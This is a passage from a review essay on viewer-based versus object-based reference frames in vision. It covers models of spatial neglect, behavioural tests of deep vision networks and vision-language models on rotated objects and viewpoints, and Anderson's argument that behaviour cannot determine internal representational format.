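Vᵢⱼ is the visual input from the edge map. hₖ(θ) is a bell-shaped function of the bar's orientation θ that peaks at map k's preferred orientation, and gₖ(C) depends on the instruction C. hₖ and gₖ scale the unit's response without moving its receptive field, an effect neuroscientists call gain modulation.

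For "go to the right" with an upright bar, the active map is the one for right-hand edges and a 0-degree orientation. If the bar turns 90 degrees anticlockwise, its own right end is at the top, so the map for top edges and a 90-degree orientation becomes active instead. The instruction therefore needs to favour only four of the 16 maps, one for each orientation.

Take a unit in the first of these maps. Suppose that its gain is 1 for "go to the right" and 0 for "go to the left", and that h has a standard deviation of 30 degrees. In every row below, the correct saccade is to the unit's own location:

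| Bar | Instruction | V | h(θ) | g(C) | This unit | A unit attached to the bar's right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Go to the right end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upright | Go to the left end | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upside down | Go to the right end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Olson and Gettner never rotated the bar, so they tested only conditions like the first two rows, where the two kinds of unit behave identically. Deneve and Pouget found a unit in their network that matched the published neuron in all four conditions they could compare. They also report, from a personal communication, that all the recorded neurons had eye-centred receptive fields when the monkeys looked at a single dot. This is hard to explain if the neurons have object-centred receptive fields, unless neurons change their coding when the task involves an object.

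The test in the third row needs an object that turns. Sabes, Breznen and Andersen (2002) used one in *Parietal Representation of Object-Based Saccades*, though they recorded from the lateral intraparietal area, in the parietal lobe, rather than the frontal region that Olson and Gettner studied. The object had a long handle and four "fingers". A light marked the tip of one finger, then the object vanished for 300 milliseconds and came back turned by 90 degrees. The monkey had to look at the same finger. One monkey took more than six months to reach 90 per cent correct, and the other never learned the version with all four fingers.

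Among 261 neurons, Sabes and colleagues found none whose receptive field rotated with the object. For most neurons, the best predictors of firing were saccade direction, the object's orientation, or both. Firing depended only slightly on which finger was the target. Sabes and colleagues don't treat the orientation effect as a separate signal about the object, because an object's orientation also determines where the possible targets are, and eye-centred neurons could be responding to those targets.

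Their analysis also shows why an object-based unit may be unnecessary. If R is the target's direction from the centre of gaze, O the object's orientation, and F the target's direction in the object's own frame, then R = O + F. Neurons that jointly encode R and O therefore also encode F, and a later stage could use F even if no neuron has an object-based receptive field.

### Neglect without object-based receptive fields

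Deneve and Pouget extend the network to neglect by assuming that each half of the brain has more units for the opposite side of objects, as it does for the opposite side of the visual field. In the extreme case, the right hemisphere would contain all the maps that serve the left sides of objects. Damage there would leave the network unable to look at an object's left side, even when the object was upside down and that side was on the viewer's right. Mozer's model can't reproduce this deficit with a stationary object. However, Deneve and Pouget's explanation uses the object's own left and right to decide which maps belong in which hemisphere.

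They argue that after such damage, the units responding to the gap in Driver's row of triangles would be less active in total when the row's direction put the gap on the left of the perceived axis. The gap would then stand out less. They give no simulated error rates to compare with the patients', so their account explains the direction of the result but not its size.

They also propose an explanation for Farah's failure to find object-based neglect. Orientation modulates the units only if the task makes it relevant, and someone reading letters scattered over a drawing can ignore which way up the drawing is. This fits the data, but without an independent way to tell when people take orientation into account, the same explanation could cover almost any missing effect.

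Mozer objected that this account of the triangles must first factor out the row's orientation, which amounts to setting up an object frame. The network is indeed given θ, since Deneve and Pouget assume that the temporal cortex computes it. It therefore does not explain how the neighbouring triangles select one of the possible axes, which is the most interesting step in the case of the triangles.

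But a network can have an object's orientation without describing the object's parts in the object's own frame. In the conversion u = R(−θ)(x − c) / s, the network has θ and the viewer-based positions x but never computes u. Mozer is right that the network needs information about the object's pose, but as Deneve and Pouget argue, it doesn't need object-based coordinates.

Deneve and Pouget add that an object-based map would make the monkeys' task harder. The brain would have to convert the image into the bar's coordinates and then convert the chosen end back into an eye movement, and each conversion is as complex as going straight from the image to the eye movement. This is a good argument about looking at the end of a bar, but it is weaker for recognition, where a system can compare object-based descriptions directly without converting them back.

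### Layers that serve several frames

The network belongs to a family of models that began with a simpler problem, finding where something is relative to the head. If a light is 10 degrees to the right of where the eyes are pointing, and the eyes are turned 10 degrees to the left, the light is straight ahead of the head. In Pouget and Sejnowski (1994), in *Spatial Representations in the Parietal Cortex May Use Basis Functions*, the response of a parietal neuron is a bell-shaped function of the light's position on the retina, r, multiplied by an S-shaped function of the eyes' position in the head, e. One way to write this is

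B(r, e) = exp(−(r − rᵢ)² / 2σ²) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(e − eⱼ) / t))

where rᵢ is the retinal position the neuron prefers, eⱼ is the eye position at which the second factor reaches half its maximum, and σ and t set how gradually the two factors change. A collection of such neurons, with different values of rᵢ and eⱼ, forms a set of basis functions, from which a later stage can build other functions by taking weighted sums. With one set of weights it gets receptive fields fixed to the retina, and with another it gets receptive fields fixed to the head.

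Pouget and Sejnowski (1997) conclude that basis functions don't depend on any one reference frame and can represent a position in several at once. This makes it harder to classify a system as viewer-based or object-based. A layer of basis functions takes viewer-based inputs, but the frame that can be read out from it depends on the readout weights. Damage to the layer should affect more than one frame, and patients with neglect do have deficits in more than one frame.

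Some patients notice every object in a scene but leave out the left side of each, a pattern that Mozer's model has difficulty producing. Silvetti, Pessa and Doricchi (2007), in *Object-centred neglect*, reproduced it with a basis-function network and matched patients' copies of drawings with several items. An earlier abstract, *Simulating object-based neglect with "real position" neurons* (2005), attributes the pattern to damage that affects the left of an eye-centred frame but leaves a head-centred frame intact. The intact frame still gives the location of every object, but when the patient looks at one, its left side presumably falls to the left of gaze and is lost.

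In the 2007 network, the units that depend on gaze have no left-to-right gradient in the eye positions they prefer. With such a gradient, damage on one side would also weaken the head-centred frame, and the network would begin to neglect whole objects on the left. Both frames are centred on the viewer, but the network separates the two kinds of neglect cleanly only because it assumes there is no gradient. *Simulating object-centred neglect with head-centred coding of space* (Silvetti, 2006) distinguishes neglect of the left side of an object as the viewer sees it from neglect of the left side of letters and words even when they are mirrored or rotated. The mechanism suits only the first kind, since turning an object upside down puts its own left side on the right of gaze.

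### Models with a frame for each object

Other models do include an object-based frame. SAIM, the model Heinke and Humphreys describe in *Attention, spatial representation and visual neglect*, copies one object at a time from the retinal image into a window of attention, wherever the object is in the image. This removes the object's position, which is the first step in converting to object-based coordinates, but SAIM isn't designed to undo rotation. Depending on where Heinke and Humphreys damaged SAIM, it showed either viewer-based neglect or neglect of one side of each object. By combining both kinds of damage, they could simulate both deficits in one patient, such as J.R., who neglected one side of the page and the opposite side of words. They think it is pointless to ask whether such a deficit is one of attention or of representation, because attention in SAIM is the competition for access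 to the window.

The copying model in Behrmann and Plaut (2001) uses the full change of coordinates. They asked patients to copy a drawing of a potted daisy, shown upright, upside down or on either side. The model stores the daisy as a tree of parts: the flower head has petals, the central stem has side stems, and each side stem has a leaf. Each part's position is defined in a frame that is centred on the part above it in the tree and that turns and scales with that part, much like Marr and Nishihara's nested frames. Twenty healthy people drew the daisy in an order that closely followed such a tree, which supports the hierarchy independently of the patients' copies.

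The model gives each part a chance of appearing in the copy. In either frame, the chance is nearly 1 on the right and about 0.9 at the midline, and it falls steeply towards the left. The model takes a weighted average of the chances in the viewer's frame and the object's frame, and multiplies it by the chance of drawing the part to which this one is attached. When only the object's frame is used, a side stem on the left has a chance of about 0.25, and the leaf attached to it has a chance of 0.06. The model leaves out parts whose chance is below a chosen threshold.

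Behrmann and Plaut chose the weights to suit each patient. For J.M. they were 0.6 for the viewer's frame and 0.4 for the object's, and for G.S. 0.25 and 0.75. The model agreed with J.M. on about 50 of 60 parts, but so would a model that drew everything, because J.M. left out only ten. The contingency coefficient, which measures whether model and patient omit the *same* parts and is 0 if there is no association, is more informative:

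| Copies | Both frames | Viewer's frame only | Object's frame only | Random omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.M., one daisy in four orientations | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| G.S., one daisy in four orientations | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| G.S., two separate upright daisies | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| G.S., two daisies joined at the stem | 0.57 | 0.002 | 0.57 | 0.16 |

The model with both frames does best outright only for J.M. For G.S.'s single daisies, the viewer's frame alone does better. Behrmann and Plaut attribute this to the order of drawing, which the model does not include. G.S. often drew the flower head first, and they argue that because a flower head has no left or right of its own, G.S. left off the petals on the viewer's left. They still prefer two frames because neither frame alone does well on both sets of copies. That preference is reasonable, but so few drawings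 are not strong evidence for it.

The weights and threshold fitted to G.S.'s responses to single daisies also worked unchanged on the pairs. This is a better test than a fresh fit, although the object's frame alone did equally well. With other weights and thresholds, the model matched two patients whom Marshall and Halligan had described, with coefficients between 0.61 and 0.68. For one of those patients, the model needed no object-based frame.

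The viewer-based alternative in these comparisons is only a fixed gradient across the page. It lacks the competition in Mozer's model, gain modulation and changes of gaze while the patient draws, so its poor fit is only weak evidence against viewer-based models in general. The tree also produces some effects of object structure by itself. When only the viewer's frame applies and the daisy lies with its head to the left, the head has a 0.75 chance of being drawn. The petals on its right have a chance of about 0.62, although they are further towards the good side, because a petal can't appear without the head.

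### A network trained on monkeys' eye movements

The models so far have hand-set connections. *Integration of allocentric and egocentric visual information in a convolutional/multilayer perceptron network* (Abedi Khoozani, Bharmauria and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with trained connections. In the task, a monkey briefly sees a dot and a landmark made of two crossing lines. The landmark later reappears alone, sometimes 8 degrees from its original location, and the monkey has to look where the dot was. When the landmark has shifted, monkeys look about a third of the way from the dot's original location to where it would be if it had moved with the landmark. "Allocentric" here means relative to the landmark, so the task concerns the location of one thing relative to another, not the parts of an object.

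A convolutional network with fixed filters receives both images in retinal coordinates. Its output and the starting position of the eyes go to a second network, which learned from more than 20,000 trials per animal to produce the monkey's eye movement. On new trials, the network explained 80 per cent of the variance in one monkey's eye movements and 75 per cent in the other's. The landmark's influence on eye movements, measured as a fraction of the landmark's shift, averaged 0.24 to 0.32 in the network and 0.30 to 0.35 in the monkeys.

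Abedi Khoozani and colleagues then blanked out the second image, so the network had no information about whether the landmark had moved. It still explained 75 per cent of the variance, but the landmark's influence fell to between 0.04 and 0.14. Most of the variance comes from the dot's position, so a model can fit the eye movements well overall and still miss the effect the experiment tests. When trained on artificial data, the full network also learned to ignore the landmark or to follow it completely. Its match to the monkeys therefore shows that it can learn their weighting of the landmark, but not why they weight it that way.

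Like neurons in the monkeys' frontal cortex, the network's output units had eye-centred response fields that shifted part of the way with the landmark. The response fields were eye-centred because Abedi Khoozani and colleagues designed the units to code eye movements in eye-centred coordinates. Much of the shift probably follows from the training, since units that code the final eye movement must reflect a landmark that changes it. The network is still a working example of a landmark influencing behaviour through an eye-centred code, without a landmark-centred map at the output.

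### What a good fit can decide

| Model | Frames built in | Data matched | Assumptions added for particular tasks or patients | Not matched, or outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozer | Viewer-based grid | Direction of effects with letter rows, tilted shapes, triangles, cues and barbells | Selectivity set for each task; input changed when targets were more common in one place | N.G.'s spelling, J.R.'s opposite errors, upside-down faces |
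| Deneve and Pouget | Eye-centred maps, with the object's orientation supplied | One neuron's pattern; direction of the triangle effect | Orientation ignored when irrelevant; each hemisphere favours one side of objects | Size of patients' deficits; how the row sets the axis |
| Silvetti and colleagues | Eye-centred and head-centred | Copies with the left of every item missing | No gradient in preferred eye positions | Neglect that turns with the object |
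| Heinke and Humphreys | Retinal map and a window that removes position | Both kinds of neglect, separately and together | Different damage for each kind | Undoing rotation |
| Behrmann and Plaut | Viewer-based and nested object-based | Copies by four patients | Weights and threshold for each patient | Order of drawing; parts moved to the wrong side |
| Abedi Khoozani and colleagues | Retinal input, eye-centred output | Two monkeys' eye movements; shifts in response fields | Trained separately on each monkey | Neglect; parts of objects |

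Deneve and Pouget's network shows that a model can reproduce the responses of Olson and Gettner's neurons, and Mozer's shows the same for the barbell results. Neither fit establishes that the brain uses the model's format, since different formats in the table produce neglect of an object's left side. A slightly better fit doesn't establish this either when only one of the models being compared has weights that can be adjusted for each patient.

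The models do predict different results for experiments that nobody in these studies ran. Recording from the supplementary eye field while the bar is upside down would distinguish Deneve and Pouget's units from object-based ones. In another experiment, patients who miss the left of every object could fix their gaze on an object's left edge, which puts the whole object on their good side. If the damage is to an eye-centred frame, as Silvetti and colleagues propose, the neglect should then largely disappear. If it is to the object's own frame, the patients should still miss the object's left side.

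## Behavioural tests given to deep vision networks

Designers choose the reference frames in most models of neglect, but nobody chooses the format in which a trained deep network represents objects. Researchers who want to know that format are therefore in much the same position as psychologists, and many of these researchers have given networks versions of the psychologists' tests and scored only the outputs. The networks tested include image classifiers, which output a category, and vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text.

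### Two networks with known frames

An older experiment shows what such scores look like when the frames are known. In *Pixels, voxels, and views*, Shin, Fowlkes and Hoiem (2018) trained two networks to produce an object's complete three-dimensional shape from one depth image, which records how far each point is from the camera. One network had to produce a viewer-based shape, turned as it was in the image, so a side view of a car should give a car seen side-on. The other had to produce an object-based shape, with every car facing the same standard direction. The networks were otherwise alike.

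To score a prediction, Shin and colleagues split space into small cubes. They counted the cubes that both the predicted and the true shape filled and divided by the number that at least one of them filled, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Frame of the output | New view of a familiar object | New object from a familiar category | New category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer-based | 0.714 | 0.570 | 0.517 |
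| Object-based | 0.902 | 0.474 | 0.309 |

The object-based network did much better than the viewer-based network on familiar objects but much worse on new categories. Shin and colleagues think this is because it has to give the same output for every view of an object, which encourages it to memorise the shapes it has seen. Consistent with this explanation, it sometimes produced a convincing shape of the wrong kind of object. The viewer-based network has to produce a different output for each view, and its mistakes were more often oversimplified shapes or slightly wrong poses.

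The ranking of these two formats would therefore reverse depending on whether an experimenter tested only familiar objects or only unfamiliar ones. This pattern doesn't always hold, since the object-based output scored slightly higher (0.41 against 0.38) in a second pair of networks tested on photographs of new objects from familiar categories. The comparison also puts the viewer-based networks at a disadvantage, because they lose points for a good shape in the wrong pose. Only the frame of the output is known, and the earlier layers of either network could use the other frame and leave the conversion to the last few layers.

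### Recognition in unusual poses

In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues put three-dimensional models of familiar objects into unusual poses, and two widely used classifiers, Inception-V3 and ResNet-50, misclassified most of the resulting images. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on 27,540 images of 17 objects, such as a tank, a park bench and a mountain bike. They chose objects that a standard network recognised more than 90 per cent of the time when nearly upright. In unusual poses, the 38 networks' accuracy dropped by an average of 29.5 per cent. The accuracy of the best network, an EfficientNet trained on 300 million images, dropped by 14.5 per cent.

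That network was trained partly on rotated and sheared pictures. It performed very well when Abbas and Deny rotated a whole picture, but less well when they turned the object in depth. This looks more like a learned tolerance of particular changes than a general conversion to object-based coordinates. This evidence isn't conclusive, because turning an object in depth hides some parts and reveals others, which also makes it harder to undo than rotating the whole picture.

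All the networks did worst when the object was rotated 90 degrees in depth, and did better at larger angles. A viewer-based system that matches outlines would show this pattern, because an object's outline from behind is roughly the mirror image of its outline from the front. Marr and Nishihara's object-based system could show it too, because a long object rotated 90 degrees may point straight at the camera, which hides its main axis.

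Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, added a comparison with 24 people. They showed 51 kinds of object without a background, and each person or model chose between two names for each picture, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. Half of the people first saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds, and a pattern of flickering squares followed each picture. Everyone later saw the same pictures again with no time limit.

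| Who was tested (2024) | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

An EfficientNet had already misclassified nearly half of the unusual poses, which makes the test harder for networks than for people. But on the rest, the best of the five classifiers still got only 82 per cent right, while people were almost perfect.

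People who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds scored about the same as the classifiers but made mistakes on different pictures. The classifiers all mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people recognised it. Similar scores are therefore poor evidence that people and classifiers use the same process, and even weaker evidence that they represent objects in the same format.

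Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people with unlimited time, but this doesn't show which format it uses to represent objects. It could have found each object's axes and compared the result with a single stored description, which is the object-based format that the usual rule would infer. A viewer-based system would do just as well if its training had covered enough views, as the paper-clip network did with four views. A system that recognised a jellyfish by its markings wouldn't need to know where any of its parts were. These models are also two years old, so the scores are a poor guide to what vision-language models can do in late 2026.

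### Matching objects and places across viewpoints

A distinctive detail helps less when the alternatives are similar objects. In one such task, people see three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of another object, and pick the odd one out. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) compares more than 300 people with VGGT, a network that learns from sets of pictures of the same scene to predict depth and camera positions. The objects included chairs, tables and meaningless shapes. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, VGGT scored 83.0 and people 78.9, but the difference was not significant. DINOv2-Large, the network that supplies VGGT's initial image features, scored only 28.5.

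VGGT was not trained to pick the odd one out, so Bonnen and colleagues used the confidence scores it outputs with its depth predictions, which should be higher for two pictures of the same object than for pictures of two different objects. For DINOv2, they compared each picture's activations. Some of the gap between the two networks may therefore come from how their choices were measured, since DINOv2's activations might contain information about shape that this comparison misses.

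VGGT's training suggests how a viewer-based system could pass the test. It could find points in two pictures that might be the same point on a surface, then check whether a single change of camera position explains all the matches. It would not need the object's own axes. An object-based system would describe the object in each picture using the object's own coordinates, then compare the descriptions. VGGT's score is consistent with either method, although its training on depth and camera positions makes the viewer-based one seem more likely.

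Vision-language models are much worse than people when the test uses places instead of objects. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts the Four Mountains Test, which clinicians use to detect problems with memory for places. The model sees a landscape with four landmarks and has to find it among four candidates with different lighting and colours. GPT-5.6 Luna got every trial right when the camera had not moved, but only 31 per cent when it had moved by 45 degrees or more. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 39 per cent right after such moves, and guessing would give 25 per cent. The only person Frey tested got 82 per cent of these trials right.

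At 135 degrees, the 16 models together got only 15 per cent right, which is clearly below chance. If the models had only failed to track the layout, they should have scored near chance, so something was biasing them towards wrong answers. Their accuracy rose slightly at 180 degrees, to 23 per cent. Frey suggests that they were matching the candidates against a mirror image of the first picture, which would be a viewer-based shortcut.

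Frey also made the wrong candidates less similar to the right one. Gemini's accuracy after a camera movement then rose from 39 to 85 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31 to 55. Frey concludes that the models have a coarse map of the place that doesn't depend on the viewpoint. The improvement shows that these two models can use something about the layout that stays the same when the viewpoint changes. This could be a map, but it could also be a few rough cues, such as which landmarks stand close together.

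The models' wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the three alternatives, whereas the person chose the most similar alternative in 10 of 14 errors. The models' pattern also fits poorly with the idea of a coarse map, because a system with such a map should most often confuse a place with the most similar alternative.

Newer models are getting better at combining views, so a failure may reflect a model's age more than its representational format. On one three-dimensional task in *MultiView-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 0.02 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.63.

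### Judging and undoing rotation

A network can recognise an object in two poses without being able to judge how the poses differ. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tested this ability directly, using photographs of 73 products on a turntable. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether an object had turned between two pictures 97.9 per cent of the time. This is easy to do without a reference frame for the object, because any difference between the pictures is enough to answer correctly. The model's accuracy fell to 40.3 per cent when it had to classify the turn as less than, equal to or more than 90 degrees. People scored 93.3 per cent on this task, and guessing would give 33.3 per cent.

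Wang and colleagues also asked for the exact angle. People were right only 56.5 per cent of the time, but their errors were mostly near misses, such as 30 degrees for 45. Three open models gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees in at least 91.8 per cent of their answers, and in at least 97.5 per cent when Wang and colleagues removed the pictures. The preference therefore seems to come mostly from language, in which "90 degrees" is a far more common phrase than "135 degrees". An experimenter who saw only the answers given with pictures might instead infer that the models describe objects by quarter turns, like Khazoum and colleagues' model of mental rotation.

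A viewer-based system could estimate the angle from how far matching points moved between the pictures. An object-based system could work out which way the object's front faced in each picture and subtract one direction from the other. When Wang and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations, the probes estimated the rough angle better than the models' own answers did. Part of the problem is therefore in the readout, and the models' poor answers don't rule out that they can use one or both methods.

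*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) tested people and models on a version of Shepard and Metzler's mental rotation task. They had to say whether two letters shown at different angles were the same or mirror images. People were right 79.6 per cent of the time. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, averaged 56.7 per cent, barely better than guessing. Writing out their reasoning first raised this only to 56.9 per cent, and three models trained to reason, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 58.1 per cent.

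Up to 90 degrees, the models were least accurate at the angles where people were slowest (r = −0.88). Budny and colleagues take this as evidence that people solve the task through a series of visual steps that the models can't carry out. The correlation alone is weak evidence, since almost any system that is less accurate at larger angles would produce it.

They also tested the idea more directly by letting o3 use software to crop and rotate the pictures. On 100 trials with rotations of 90 degrees or more, o3 got 88.8 per cent right and people got 75.2 per cent, while the reasoning models without such tools got 48.4 per cent. If o3 rotated one picture until it lined up with the other, it passed the test using an entirely viewer-based method.

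An object-based system could also pass Budny and colleagues' task, but only if its coordinates distinguished a letter's left from its right, as Tarr and Pinker's argument about mirror images implies. A network whose object-based format lacked this distinction would name rotated letters well but do badly at the task, so failing it isn't evidence of a viewer-based format.

Both tests give the model two pictures to compare, whereas *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested whether nine open models could predict what a picture would show after a rotation. They did poorly, and were also unreliable at picking out the upside-down version of a picture from four candidates. A viewer-based system could pass by rotating the picture internally, and an object-based system could pass by working out the new view from its description of the object and the new pose.

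### Clinical and laboratory batteries

Between August and November 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took 51 tests of vision, including 29 from batteries for assessing patients and research volunteers. Clinicians usually count a score as a deficit if it is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude each had deficits on 18 tests and Gemini on 16. All three models were good at naming ordinary drawings but poor at comparing simple features such as line lengths and at recognising shapes that overlapped or were partly hidden.

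In a patient, such a profile would suggest damage to particular stages of vision. But a network may never have had these abilities, so its profile may only reflect what it learned from pictures and captions. The profile also provides little evidence about reference frames, because the battery omitted drawing tasks, which have often revealed neglect of one side of objects in patients.

The models did well at matching objects across views. In one of these tests, the wrong option was a different object of the same kind, seen from the same viewpoint as the target, so choosing the more similar picture would usually fail. But the right option was never turned by more than 90 degrees, so viewer-based features that change slowly with viewpoint could be enough to pass, as could an object-based description.

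That test used images from MindSet: Vision, a free toolbox that Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, built around 30 findings from psychology. Its images come with code for changing one property at a time, which most collections of photographs don't allow. Three of its image sets bear on reference frames:

- *2D transformations* contains line drawings that the toolbox moves, rotates in the picture plane or resizes.
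- *Viewpoint invariance* contains objects that differ by controlled turns in depth.
- *Relational versus coordinate changes* compares moving a part so that its relation to another part changes with moving it so that the relation stays the same.

The changes in the first set correspond to the three steps of converting to object-based coordinates. A network that copes with movement but not rotation would behave as though it only subtracted the object's centre. However, a convolutional network can cope with movement without finding the object's centre, because it applies the same filters everywhere and then pools their responses.

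Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks for nine of the 30 findings. People are especially sensitive to changes in the relations between an object's parts, but the networks were not, judging by how much each change altered their activations. This is evidence against a human-like structural description in these networks, whatever frame of reference it might use. A network that passed this test could be recording relations such as "above" and "beside" along the picture's axes, as in Biederman's theory, or along the object's own axes. An experimenter would also have to rotate the objects to tell which.

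### The viewer's left and the object's left

Researchers can test a vision-language model's frame of reference directly by asking it where an object is. For example, a photograph might show a woman facing the camera with a cup in her right hand, so that the cup is on the left of the picture. If the model's output places the cup on her left, the model seems to have used the viewer's frame.

Models often make errors of this kind. According to Frey, ViewSpatial-Bench (2025) found that models reason competently in the camera's frame of reference but fail in that of another person or thing in the scene. SpinBench (2026) found a strong bias towards the viewer's perspective across 43 models, on tasks where people were right 91 per cent of the time. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the model must find the picture that shows a named side of an object, such as its left or back. GPT-5.4 got 75.9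 per cent right in 2026, and people got everything right.

Such questions are ambiguous because "left" has more than one meaning. The left side of a car is usually the driver's left when facing forward, but the left-hand drawers of a desk are on the left of someone sitting at it. English speakers use "the ball is to the left of the car" to mean either the car's own left or the viewer's. A model has to learn from text which meaning people usually intend. If captions mostly describe where things are in the picture, the model may answer with the picture's left even if its visual layers represent the car in its own coordinates.

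A correct answer is just as ambiguous. A model with only viewer-based positions could put the cup on the woman's right by using a verbal rule that left and right swap when someone faces the camera. An object-based system could give the same answer by reading off the side of her body directly.

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tested models on questions about changes of viewpoint, using a series of rotations without pictures. Qwen2.5-32B handles only text, so it can't have used a visual format, but it still got 88.6 per cent right with two steps and 62.3 per cent with five. People made no errors.

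Experimenters can reduce the influence of language by specifying whose left they mean and having the model choose a picture instead of a word. They can also turn the woman to face sideways. Her left is then toward or away from the camera, so swapping "left" and "right" no longer gives the answer. A viewer-based system could still pass by estimating which way she faces and calculating her left from that, but it would have to convert between coordinate systems rather than just swap the words.

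### A neglect experiment for a deep network

None of these tests degrades one side of the visual input more than the other, though neglect in patients is informative because of this asymmetry. Mozer degraded one side in a hand-built model, and the same method would work on a trained network.

To copy Mozer's gradient in a vision transformer that cuts a picture into 14 columns of patches, an experimenter could blank out patches at random. The chance of keeping a patch would start at 0.30 on the left and rise by about 0.05 per column until it reaches 0.90. The network would then have to report whether a shape has a small gap in one side. The shape needs an obvious top, so that its own left side is clear even when it is upside down.

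| Shape | Gap on the shape's own | Gap on the viewer's | If errors follow the viewer's frame | If errors follow the shape's frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Left | Left | Missed more often | Missed more often |
| Upright | Right | Right | Found more often | Found more often |
| Upside down | Left | Right | Found more often | Missed more often |
| Upside down | Right | Left | Missed more often | Found more often |

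Networks may be worse at upside-down shapes in general, so the experimenter should compare the two sides at each orientation. The experimenter should also test the undamaged network and one with the gradient reversed, in case the network or the pictures already favour one side. A tilt of 45 degrees would not be enough, because the shape's left side would still be further to the viewer's left than its right side. The rotating barbell would need a network that processes video, since a network given only the final picture gets no information about the rotation.

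The result is hard to interpret because the patches on the viewer's left are blanked out before any layer processes the image. Even if the network later converts everything into object-based coordinates, it has no information about what was in those patches, so both formats predict errors that follow the viewer's frame. Errors that followed the shape's frame would have to come from the later layers, but Mozer's work suggests that the cause could be competition within a viewer-based map rather than object-based coordinates.

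Further training after the damage could make the test more informative. The experimenter could keep the gradient in place and train the network only on upright shapes, so that it learns to rely less on their left sides, then remove the gradient and show the shapes upside down. The network should now miss gaps on the viewer's left if it learned to discount positions on that side, or on the viewer's right if it learned to discount the shape's own left. The two sides of each shape would have to be mirror images apart from the gap, or the network might learn to ignore a particular part wherever it appears.

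Even this version has a viewer-based explanation. A network that stores separate views of upright and upside-down shapes might link their matching parts, so that learning to ignore a part in one view also weakened the matching part in the other. Testing orientations that the network had not seen either before or after the damage would make that explanation less likely. None of the network studies described here has tried either version.

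## How far behaviour can determine internal format

The neglect test proposed for networks has the same problem as many of the human experiments. Whatever the result, the other format could have produced it with a different process operating on that format. Some of this ambiguity comes from particular experimental designs, but some is unavoidable because it is mathematically possible for two systems to have different internal codes and still give the same response to every possible input. No experiment that records only responses can tell such systems apart.

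### Two codes, one set of responses

Suppose a system turns an image x into an internal code h(x), and its readout r turns the code into a response, r(h(x)). Now take any invertible change T, which is a change that some other operation, T⁻¹, can always undo. Build a second system whose code is T(h(x)) and whose readout first applies T⁻¹ and then does whatever r does. Its response is

r(T⁻¹(T(h(x)))) = r(h(x))

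This holds for every image, including objects in poses that neither system has met before. Extra trials and cleverer stimuli therefore don't help.

Viewer-based and object-based descriptions are related by such a T, provided that both include the object's pose. For the mug turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, both systems store the same pose, but the viewer-based system puts the dot at (4, 5) and the object-based system puts it at (3, 0). T converts the first code to the second, and T⁻¹ converts it back. The viewer-based system has to apply T before it can recognise the mug, and the object-based system has to apply T⁻¹ before it can reach for the mug. But both systems can do both tasks, and someone who sees only the reaches and the answers can't tell which system is which.

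If an object-based system discards the pose, T is no longer invertible. The system then can't reach for the mug, a failure that is immediately visible in its behaviour. We can infer from this failure that information is missing, but not which reference frame the remaining information is in.

The readout must also be able to compute T⁻¹. To undo the conversion, it has to multiply the dot's coordinates by the sine and cosine of the stored angle. A readout that only takes weighted sums can't multiply one part of the code by another, so it couldn't undo the conversion. An experimenter who knew the readout had this limit could use it to tell the two codes apart.

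### The dispute over mental images

Psychologists ran into the same problem in the 1970s while debating what people store when they picture something. One side thought that mental images have a picture-like format, and the other thought that they consist of propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could never show which side was right. A representation yields no predictions until someone specifies the processes that work on it, so an experiment always tests a representation and a process together, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

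Anderson's argument goes further than the one above because it also covers the steps between input and output. Let P be a process that takes the first system from one internal state to the next, for example by turning a mental image slightly. The second system can use the process

P* = T P T⁻¹

which, reading from right to left, converts the state to the first system's format, applies P, and converts the result back. The two systems then pass through corresponding states in the same order. If each step also takes the same time in both, their reaction times will match too.

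It is doubtful that the second system could be fast enough, since it has to do three things in the time the first takes to do one. Anderson accepted that knowledge of the brain could rule out such speed, but thought nobody had that knowledge. Anderson also expected that there would usually be a simpler process than the three-part one. The example he gave came from experiments in which people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. A picture-like model could store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turn the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, and compare it with a stored grid. A propositional model could store a list of the letter's line segments with their lengths and angles, and change the angles that give the letter's orientation by a small amount at each step. Both models take longer for larger tilts, although the second never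 turns a picture. Anderson thought the assumption that people slowly update a number was no more arbitrary than the assumption that they slowly rotate an image.

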